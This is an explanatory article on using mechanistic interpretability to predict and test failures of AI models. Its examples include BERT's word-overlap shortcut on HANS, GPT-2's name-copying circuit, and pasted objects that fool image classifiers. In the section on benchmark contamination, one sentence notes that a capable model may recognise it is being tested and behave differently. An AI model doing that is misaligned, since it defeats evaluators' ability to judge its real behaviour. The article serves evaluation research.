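# Predicting failures of AI models from their internal mechanisms, and testing the predictions

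## What a benchmark score leaves open about a model

Researchers can test an artificial intelligence (AI) model by predicting its failures from its internal mechanisms. They study how the trained model computes its answers, predict which inputs will make that computation go wrong, then build such inputs and check whether the model fails on them. The approach grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Most testing of AI models looks only at their outputs.

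Behavioural evaluation judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, scored by the share of correct answers. In red-teaming, another form, testers look for inputs that cause harmful or mistaken behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate behavioural methods as fast, cheap and essential to everyday development. The case for studying a model's internal mechanisms is compatible with that assessment.

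Different computations can produce the same benchmark score, so the score alone doesn't show how a model will behave on inputs outside the test. People who use it to predict that behavior assume that whatever computation produced the right answers on the test will also produce them elsewhere. Suppose a test asks which of the whole numbers from 3 to 8 are prime. A program that searches for divisors gets every answer right, and so does one that only checks whether the number is odd. They give different answers for 9, which isn't on the test. A longer test rules out some computations, but any finite test leaves others possible.

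### A test built from a guess

A famous example from 2019 involves language models doing natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The standard dataset, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), has 392,702 training examples. BERT, a Google language model that was then among the strongest, got 84 per cent right on the MNLI test.

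McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models might reach such scores by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They also considered two narrower versions. One accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause from the premise, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

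They arrived at this by reasoning from the training data and from the designs of the models then in use, some of which ignore word order. They did not look inside a model. In MNLI, they counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could account for them with a different shortcut based on the negation.

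To test this guess, the researchers built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. To rule out other explanations for a failure, they used only nouns that were plausible in every role, since a model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without parsing it. They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions being tested. People found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers scored 75 per cent on the pairs with entailment and 77 per cent on those without, whereas the shortcut would produce lopsided scores. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

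BERT scored between 95 and 99 per cent on the pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. On the pairs where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16 per cent for word overlap, 4 per cent for unbroken runs of words and 16 per cent for clauses, while random guessing would score 50 per cent. Three other models of quite different design scored no higher than 11 per cent on any of these groups.

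So the guess found a real failure mode, a describable class of inputs on which a model errs for a common reason. It is less clear how far the guess identified that reason. A matched control is an input like the targeted one but without the property said to cause the failure. HANS has no such control for word overlap, because every pair has complete overlap, including the pairs that the models got right. A model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and actors would produce the same results. BERT's errors were also more uneven than a plain overlap rule predicts. It was right on 39 per cent of the pairs with conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") and on none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

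When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to roughly 100 per cent. In a further run, they held back the passive sentences whose answer is "entailment" but kept the other passives. BERT then got every one of the held-back sentences wrong. They thought BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. A high score on HANS would have hidden this new shortcut, just as the MNLI score had hidden the earlier one.

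### One hundred copies of one model

A single careful study of a model would cover all its copies if training it in the same way on the same data always produced the same computation. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested whether it does by training BERT on MNLI one hundred times. All the copies started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

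The copies varied widely in their results on HANS, but gave almost the same answers on new examples like those in MNLI. On these examples, two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. All hundred copies got 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and 526 wrong.

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap misleads (all five templates) | 5% | 55% | 28% |
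| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – premise in the passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

MNLI examples are in-distribution for these models, meaning they resemble the training data, while HANS examples are out-of-distribution, or systematically unlike that data. The models' scores varied by about one percentage point on MNLI but by fifty on HANS. Their item-by-item agreement on MNLI rules out the explanation that the copies reached similar totals by making different mistakes.

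The highest-scoring copy, at 55 per cent, was barely better than chance, so the experiment did not separate models that understood syntax from models that did not. BERT is also old and small by current standards. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) used HANS and two similar test sets to study the same weakness, and reported that it lessened as models grew larger and trained for longer. Still, for models of any size, near-identical scores on a standard test are weak evidence of near-identical computation.

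Later studies of the same hundred copies found the difference inside them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the internal settings of two copies in varying proportions and tested each blend on ordinary MNLI data. Blends did well when the two copies behaved alike on HANS and poorly when they behaved differently. By this measure the copies fell into two clusters, one that treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words and one that used some syntax. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst copies on HANS and attached the first layers of one copy to the last layers of another. Joining copies at an early layer caused almost no loss of accuracy. Past about three quarters of the way through the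 network, joining a good copy to a bad one reduced accuracy considerably, while joining two copies from the same group did not.

Both teams made these measurements with MNLI data alone, so ordinary inputs were enough to show that the copies computed differently. Juneja and colleagues point out that the two clusters also differed somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so the standard score gave some sign of the split. More important for predicting failures, neither measurement would have shown which sentences the models were likely to get wrong, and the researchers knew what the two groups meant because HANS already existed.

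HANS is therefore hard to improve on. Its designers found a large failure in the leading model of the day with a hunch, some counting in the training data and a page of templates. An internal analysis takes far more expert time and computing. It is worthwhile if it finds failures that a thoughtful person with the task and the training data would have missed, or if it identifies the failing inputs more exactly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers found the shortcuts in language inference by trial and error. They argue that analysing a model's internals could help generate challenge sets before anyone stumbles on the problem, though their paper mostly proposes this approach rather than demonstrating it.

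### The arithmetic of rare triggers

The MNLI score showed so little partly because few examples contradict the overlap shortcut. The training set has 261 of them, about one in 1,500. A development set of 9,815 examples made in the same way should contain six or seven, and getting all of them wrong would lower a BERT copy's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Rarer failures can escape a benchmark altogether. Suppose that one input in 10,000 triggers a failure and that an evaluator draws 1,000 test items at random from the same population of inputs. Each item has a probability of 0.9999 of not being a trigger. The probability that none of the 1,000 is a trigger is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.905. The benchmark therefore contains at least one trigger with probability

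1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of including none that trigger the failure, in which case even careful marking cannot reveal it. The evaluator would need about 30,000 items for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger. A service that handles a million such inputs a day would run into the failure about 100 times a day. Even if the model gets all 1,000 benchmark items right, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

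If a hypothesis identifies a class of inputs on which the model fails half the time, ten inputs from that class will produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent. This gain over random sampling comes entirely from knowing which inputs to test, so a wrong hypothesis provides none. The ten inputs also don't show how often the class occurs in real use, which a random sample does estimate. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and found recurring disputes over whether to test typical inputs or deliberately difficult ones. They concluded that the choice depends on the purpose of the test.

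Test questions in the training data, known as contamination, can raise a model's score without improving its ability. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on copies of a mathematics benchmark, and the gains vanished once the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models from one another. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly, which Barez and colleagues count among the deeper limits of behavioural evaluation.

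### What researchers can see inside a model

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect and change every number in it, but making sense of those numbers is difficult. The example below uses the sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor" to introduce the vocabulary and show how the tools would apply. The components it describes are invented for illustration.

*Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The hundred copies of BERT have different weights. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change from one sentence to another. The version of BERT in those experiments has 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 activations for every word or word fragment, so "doctor" has one set of 768 numbers after the first layer and another after the second.

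BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each of its layers has 12 *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in a text. One head might carry information about "actor" to the position of "paid", so that later layers can compute who did the paying. Information can move in either direction in BERT, whereas in models that write text it moves only from earlier positions to later ones.

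A *feature* is a direction in activation space, or a single unit (neuron), that researchers take to stand for a concept. If the activations shift in the same direction whenever a sentence is in the passive voice, that direction is a candidate for a "passive" feature. Single neurons would be more convenient, and some have a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the 2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

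A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It might turn the 768 activations at "paid" into three active features out of 20,000, one of which responds to passives, one to money and one to the past tense. Lee and colleagues caution that the features in the dictionary depend partly on the texts used to train it.

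A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Given the activations at "doctor", a probe might predict whether the doctor is the one who pays. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can tell subjects from objects, yet on HANS it failed every pair in which the two are swapped.

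Researchers intervene on a model to learn what it uses. In *ablation*, they remove or neutralise a component and see how the output changes. If BERT's answer about the doctor and the actor stays the same with an attention head switched off, that head probably did not matter for the answer, although another component may have compensated for its loss. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher could run BERT on "The doctor paid the actor", save the activations at "paid", and insert them while BERT reads "The doctor was paid by the actor". If the answer changes to match the first sentence, those activations carry information that determines the answer.

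A *circuit* is a set of connected components that, according to its discoverers, carries out one task inside a model. In the example of the doctor and the actor, it might consist of a head that detects the passive, another head that matches each noun to its role, and a few neurons in a later layer that use the comparison to produce an answer. Identifying a circuit means claiming which part does what and in which order, which is a stronger claim than any probe can support.

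### From a finding to a test

Findings from these tools can be used to predict failures. Suppose ablation and patching on ordinary MNLI pairs point to one attention head that matches words across the two sentences and ignores their order. A researcher turns this into a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim about which internal computation produces a behaviour, specific enough to be proved wrong. Here the hypothesis is that BERT answers "entailment" because this head detects a complete match. It implies that BERT will fail on pairs with complete overlap but different meanings. The researcher writes such pairs as targeted test cases and gives each a matched control, for instance by changing "The doctor paid the actor" to "The doctor compensated the actor", which breaks the overlap without changing the correct answer. If BERT fails on the targeted pairs but answers the controls correctly, the result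 supports the hypothesis. If it fails on both, overlap is not the cause. If it answers both correctly, the head does less than the researcher thought or other parts of the network correct for it. In either of the last two cases, the hypothesis needs revision before the next round of tests.

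## From an internal finding to a prediction about inputs

Using a mechanism to predict which inputs a model will fail on takes several inferences, any of which can be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers often test a claimed mechanism more narrowly, by predicting the effect of an ablation or another intervention. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also judge interpretability work by how well it predicts responses to new inputs. An intervention changes a chosen component while the input stays the same, but a new input can change the activity of every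 component at once.

### Five steps and their assumptions

The inference runs as follows:

1. State what the component computes and which cues it uses.
2. Name the condition under which those cues mislead it.
3. Describe inputs that meet the condition and still have a clear correct answer.
4. State the wrong output to expect, and roughly how often it should occur.
5. State which result would refute the hypothesis.

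Finding where a component is does not show what it computes. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a part of the network that affects a behaviour without working out what operation it performs. They give the example of research on how language models recall facts. Researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not reliably change the facts the models recalled.

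The cues are just as easy to misidentify. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and testing it on sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish the two. Only the first reading implies that the model will get female doctors wrong.

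Suppose a researcher guesses that the cue is a mention of a doctor. The cue should then cause an error whenever the doctor is a woman. "The doctor is my sister" meets that condition, and its correct Spanish translation is clear. "The teacher is my sister" can serve as the matched control. The prediction assumes that the neuron affects the translation of the new sentence as it did the old ones. But the word "sister" might keep the neuron from becoming active, or later layers might not use its activity. Evidence from the old sentences cannot rule out either possibility, and most predictions of this kind depend on neither being true.

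The expected error is "el doctor", but someone who knows only what the neuron does can't predict how often it will appear, because that depends on the rest of the network. If the neuron alone determines the gender, the model should make the mistake nearly every time. If another component responds to "sister" and makes the feminine more likely, the model may never make it, even though the researcher described the neuron correctly.

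The hypothesis fails its test if the model handles female doctors as well as it handles female teachers. Even then, the researcher can blame another assumption, for example by supposing that some component compensated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard for such repairs, which is that a revised theory makes progress only if it predicts something new. By that standard, a researcher who supposes that a component compensated must also predict where it will fail to do so.

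### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out most of this sequence on a real model. They studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Below, "the giver" refers to John and "the receiver" to Mary.

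GPT-2 assigns a score, called a logit, to every word or word fragment that could come next. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the receiver's name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average gap was about 3.6. A gap of *d* makes one name e^*d* times as probable as the other, so Mary was typically about 35 times as probable as John.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage, they patched in one head's activations from a sentence with three unrelated names and let the change travel only along a chosen route. The route mattered if this shrank the gap between the model's scores for John and Mary.

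The process starts at the second "John", where some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Other heads get the same information in two steps. One head copies information about the first "John" to the word after it, and a later head retrieves it from there at the second "John". Both routes produce a signal that "John" has occurred before.

Four more heads use this signal at the final word, "to". They place about half of their attention on the second "John" and pass on two pieces of information, the name and the position of its first occurrence. Both make the next group of heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by patching in activations from altered sentences. Reversing the position information alone made GPT-2 slightly favor John over Mary, and reversing both made it favor John about as strongly as it had originally favored Mary.

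The last group, the name mover heads, attend from the final word to the earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to. Because the signal directs their attention away from John, they place 59 per cent of it on Mary. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

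This account is unusually complete, but it has gaps. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three main name movers, the score gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. When they neutralised every head outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's gap. But they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the model must have been using something the circuit lacks.

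### Repeating the other name

By this account, GPT-2 avoids John because his name has occurred twice. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues analysed, the repeated name always belonged to the giver, so this cue never misled the model. It should mislead the model when Mary's name also occurs twice, as in "John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a book to", which an English reader would still easily complete with "Mary".

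In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition should respond to the second "Mary" just as they respond to the second "John". The suppressing heads then have two names to act on. If they steer the name movers away from John and Mary equally, the gap disappears and GPT-2 outputs the wrong name about half the time. If they suppress John more strongly, the error rate will be lower. The analysis of ordinary sentences doesn't show which will happen, and Wang and colleagues did not predict a specific error rate.

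The control used the same templates with an extra sentence about John instead of Mary ("John was tired"). This adds the same number of words and names, but Mary still occurs only once. The circuit should handle these prompts correctly, so a rise in errors would suggest that the extra sentence itself was the cause.

| Sentences | Average score gap | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
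|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the giver (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the receiver (targeted) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The targeted sentences raised the error rate more than thirtyfold, while the control sentences were slightly easier than the ordinary ones. The prediction from the circuit was therefore right about the direction of the effect and the contrast between targeted and control sentences. It was less accurate about the size of the effect, since the error rate of 23 per cent was far below the 50 per cent expected if the model treated both names equally.

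Wang and colleagues wrote that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they did not fully understand what happened inside the model when it processed them. The result is also an early demonstration on a small model, with short sentences built from templates. Someone who guessed that GPT-2 prefers whichever name it has seen less often would run the same test and the same control. A fuller set of controls has to separate rival explanations such as this one.

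In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined what happened inside the model. On 200 sentences with both names repeated, the score gap fell from 3.484 to 2.118. They describe this as the model preferring the right name about 89 per cent of the time. That figure matches the probability given by the average gap, 1/(1 + e^−2.118), whereas Wang and colleagues counted sentences, so the implied 11 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 23 per cent. Nainani and colleagues then added a third mention of Mary ("Mary sat on a bench"). If the heads suppressed whichever name had the most mentions, GPT-2 should now have answered "John", but it still scored "Mary" higher, by 1.227 on average.

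One of the suppressing heads split its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", much as the derivation assumes, but two others attended mostly to John. Nainani and colleagues also searched for a new circuit on these sentences and found the same 26 heads, with ten added connections that carry information about the second "Mary". The assumption that the circuit would matter on the new inputs was therefore correct. The mistake was to expect every suppressing head to respond equally to any repeated name.

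They also noticed that GPT-2 did better when Mary's name came before John's at the start, and they traced this to an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The explanation is plausible, but they found the head by looking for something that would explain the order effect, so the explanation still needs to be tested with a new prediction.

They also ran the original circuit on its own, and it handled the altered sentences better than the whole model did, with a gap of 2.722 where Mary occurred twice and 3.174 where she occurred three times. This happened because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations, which here included the connections from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The isolated circuit therefore had no information that Mary's name had been repeated. Someone who used it to simulate the model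 would have predicted almost no failures, while someone who took the three-part procedure literally would have predicted a breakdown. Both predictions come from the same finding, and GPT-2's behaviour fell between them.

### Three kinds of prediction

In machine learning, a "prediction" usually means a model's output. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. Even in the scientific sense, researchers use model internals to predict different things.

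The prediction about the double-Mary sentences covers a class of inputs, those that repeat the receiver's name. Researchers identified this class by analysing the circuit. Before the analysis, GPT-2 was right on 99.3 per cent of the sentences in the dataset, and that score gave no indication that repeated receivers would be a problem.

Li and colleagues predicted which general rule a model would follow. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the other, the brackets must also nest properly, so ")(" is valid only under the first rule. The researchers could usually tell from a model's attention patterns on ordinary strings which rule it would apply to strings like ")(". But they had specified both rules, and the strings that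 are valid under only one of them, before they examined the models' internals.

A narrower question is whether one particular answer is wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal variables that play a causal role in a task to predict whether the model's output was correct. Their tasks included recalling knowledge and following instructions. A method like this could flag likely errors while a model is in use. However, someone still has to supply the input, and flagging one input does not by itself show what that input has in common with other failures.

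Only a prediction about a class of inputs can reveal a failure that nobody had listed. The other two kinds of prediction help people decide how far to trust a model on cases they already have or have already thought of. A method can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a high success rate in flagging wrong answers is not evidence that it will find new failure modes.

### Predicting a failure and explaining one afterwards

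Researchers can also start from a known failure and search the network for its cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this with the same task and model in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person hands one of eight objects to another, and it completed 79.7 per cent of them correctly. This figure does not conflict with the 99.3 per cent, because they required the model to produce the right name outright, which is harder than scoring it above the other name. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to see which features were more active when the model failed.

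One feature stood out, with an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. A public catalogue labels it as responding to cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object, compared with 19 of the 255 sentences with other objects. An obvious explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept from computer security, which interferes with working out who receives what.

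Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote down that explanation and then tried to disprove it. If it were right, removing the feature should have restored the correct answers, but the number of correct answers fell from three out of 45 to two. When they generated new sentences with other random seeds, the model still failed on between 75 and 93 per cent of those with "the keys", but this feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. A probe on the raw activations predicted the failures as well as a classifier that used the hundred best features. They concluded that the model did have trouble with "keys" but that their explanation was wrong. They did not rule out a cause that involved several features or an earlier layer.

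The failures may have a more mundane cause in the wording of the sentences. "John gave the keys to" can continue with "the house" as naturally as with a name, and the scoring would count "the" as a failure. This explanation and the cryptographic one fit the 45 sentences equally well, so testing them requires working out what each predicts for other inputs. If the wording causes the failures, "John gave the answer to" should cause similar trouble, since "the question" could follow, although answers have nothing to do with encryption. If the feature causes them, "the answer" should be harmless, and other words that activate the feature should cause failures.

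Explanations after the fact are weak evidence because a researcher has so many to choose from. In the first run, 146 features differed between failures and successes by a strict statistical standard, enough to support a convincing explanation based on almost any cause, including a wrong one. A prediction made beforehand is stronger evidence because, if the researcher is wrong about the mechanism, the chosen inputs will probably be ordinary ones that the model handles correctly.

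Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that illustrates the intuition behind Whewell's view. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred tosses in advance, including heads on the hundredth, and is right about the first 99. Both now hold the same theory, and the same evidence fits it. Still, most people would trust the second person's prediction more, because getting 99 tosses right by luck is very unlikely and the success suggests a reliable method.

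The sceptics have a good point about timing. John Maynard Keynes thought that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its support, and that hypotheses proposed in advance only look better because the people who proposed them usually had independent grounds for them. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* later defends the view that whether the hypothesis or the data came first does not matter in itself. Data can also support a hypothesis built from them. For example, someone who draws many tickets from an urn and uses them to estimate the share of black ones has excellent evidence for the estimate.

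A common compromise between the two positions is to ask whether the researcher used the evidence to build the hypothesis. This test suits interpretability well. If a team derives a failure from a circuit and then learns that users reported it years ago, those reports still support its account of the circuit, as long as the team didn't use them to find the circuit. When a team instead starts from a known failure and searches for a feature that matches it, the match is little evidence until the team uses the feature to find another failure.

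By this standard, the double-Mary result supports the circuit. Wang and colleagues built their account from sentences in which only the giver's name occurred twice, so they did not use the failures to build it. The control made their prediction riskier, because anyone who expected GPT-2 to fail when given an extra sentence would have expected it to fail on the control too. The support would be stronger if no sensible person would have made the prediction without looking inside the model, but by their own account someone could have.

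## Failures predicted from what neurons and features respond to

Wang and colleagues traced 26 attention heads before they could predict an error in GPT-2. A simpler method needs only one neuron or feature. Researchers describe what it responds to and use the model's weights to find which class it makes more likely. They then add something it responds to to an input from a different class. For example, if a neuron responds to baseballs and makes the answer "great white shark" more likely, researchers can paste a baseball into a photograph of a whale and test whether the model mistakes the whale for a shark.

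Most of this work uses image classifiers, because the arithmetic of their last layer is simple. The layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every unit's activation by a weight and adding up the results. If a unit has weight *w*₁ for the wrong class and *w*₂ for the right one, content that raises its activation by Δ reduces the right class's lead by (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × Δ. For example, if the right class leads by 3 points and the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, the activation has to rise by more than 5 for the classifier to output the wrong class.

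This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but a pasted object also activates other units and hides part of the image. So an error supports the hypothesis only if other things pasted into the same image are less likely to cause one.

### A baseball next to a whale

In an early example, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, which won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They ran a million of these photographs through the network and saved the activations at one random spot in each. They arranged the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activations, generated a picture that would produce roughly that average, and estimated which classes the cell supported.

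To look for failures, the researchers compared two classes and arranged the cells by how much more each cell supported one class than the other. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

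A second comparison, between frying pans and woks, suggested that noodles would push the answer towards "wok". Noodles had less effect than the baseball, which fits the map, where the noodle pictures were closer to the middle.

The team then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the model's classification to the predicted class for about two in five photographs, or about one in two when the team chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects did more than cover the animal or the pan. A tennis ball would have been a closer control than noise for testing whether the stitching matters, since some other bright, round object might have worked as well.

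People chose the comparisons and the patches, so the figure of two in five describes selected examples. Carter and colleagues warn that some comparisons yield no such patches and that some pictures on the map have no effect when pasted in, so a prediction taken at random from the map would probably do worse.

The baseball is also more surprising than the noodles. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans, which anyone looking through them could have noticed. Photographs of sharks contain no hint about baseballs, so the baseball is the better example of a failure that a thoughtful person with the task and the training data would have missed.

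### Describing neurons with logic

Carter and colleagues interpreted their pictures by eye. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) had a program write the descriptions. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise scenes. They showed it images in which people had labelled the regions with 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours. For each unit, the program marked the places where activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, then searched for a combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that picked out the same places. The best single-concept description of one unit was "bullring", but a description using ten concepts showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

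They scored each description by dividing the number of places that both the description and the unit picked out by the number that at least one of them picked out. Allowing ten concepts in a description raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a loose fit. If a unit and its description each pick out 100 places, a score of 0.099 means they share only about 18.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units and found that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. One unit that supported the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". The blue water also caused errors in other networks trained on the same photographs,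 but the igloo did not. Mu and Andreas took this as a sign that the blue-water error came from a bias in the training data and the igloo error from a quirk of one network.

The researchers applied the same method to natural language inference, using an older type of network trained on 570,000 sentence pairs. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis and supported the answer "contradiction". They took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", which entails the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, the model answered "contradiction", as they had predicted.

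Another neuron responded when the two sentences shared more than three quarters of their words, and it supported "entailment". This is close to the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had guessed without examining a model's internals. The program can describe neurons only with concepts from a list, and it found this one only because Mu and Andreas, who knew of McCoy's work, had listed word overlap.

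In the language experiment, a close fit between a neuron and its description was also a rough warning sign. The better a description fitted a neuron in the sentence model, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60), whereas the scene network showed the opposite relation. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on more than a few words, so a neuron that a short rule describes well is probably following a shortcut. An evaluator could examine such neurons first.

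Mu and Andreas picked their examples by hand and gave no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted images, the igloo worked quite reliably and another example less so. They did not compare the chosen insertions with random ones, so it is hard to say how much the descriptions helped.

### From generated pictures to real objects

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) first chose an error to cause, such as classifying a bee as a fly. A program then adjusted the activations inside an image generator until the generated picture, when placed in photographs of bees, caused the classifier ResNet50 to classify them as flies. A person looked at several of these pictures for a common theme. For bees and flies, the theme was coloured balls, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. Adding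 a traffic light to one photograph of a bee changed the network's output from 55 per cent confidence in "bee" to 97 per cent confidence in "fly".

The researchers needed the traffic light because a generated picture may work through patterns that people overlook. If an ordinary object with the same theme also causes the error, the theme is a more plausible explanation. But the evidence is thin. For most pairs, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches and showed the six of the 50 photographs on which the chosen patch worked best. They compared the generated pictures with ordinary photographs of the target class, but they didn't compare the traffic light with random objects. They called this part a proof of concept.

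It is also only loosely a mechanistic hypothesis. The program used the network's internals to improve the pictures, but the resulting claim, that the network classifies bees with coloured balls as flies, does not mention any component of the network.

A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for natural objects. Their program made ten generated patches for each pair of classes. It compared the activations these patches produced near the end of the network with those from 265,457 natural images and kept the 300 most similar images, excluding any that already looked like the target class to the network. It then pasted the 300 into photographs and kept the ten that most raised the network's confidence in the target class. People only had to describe the results.

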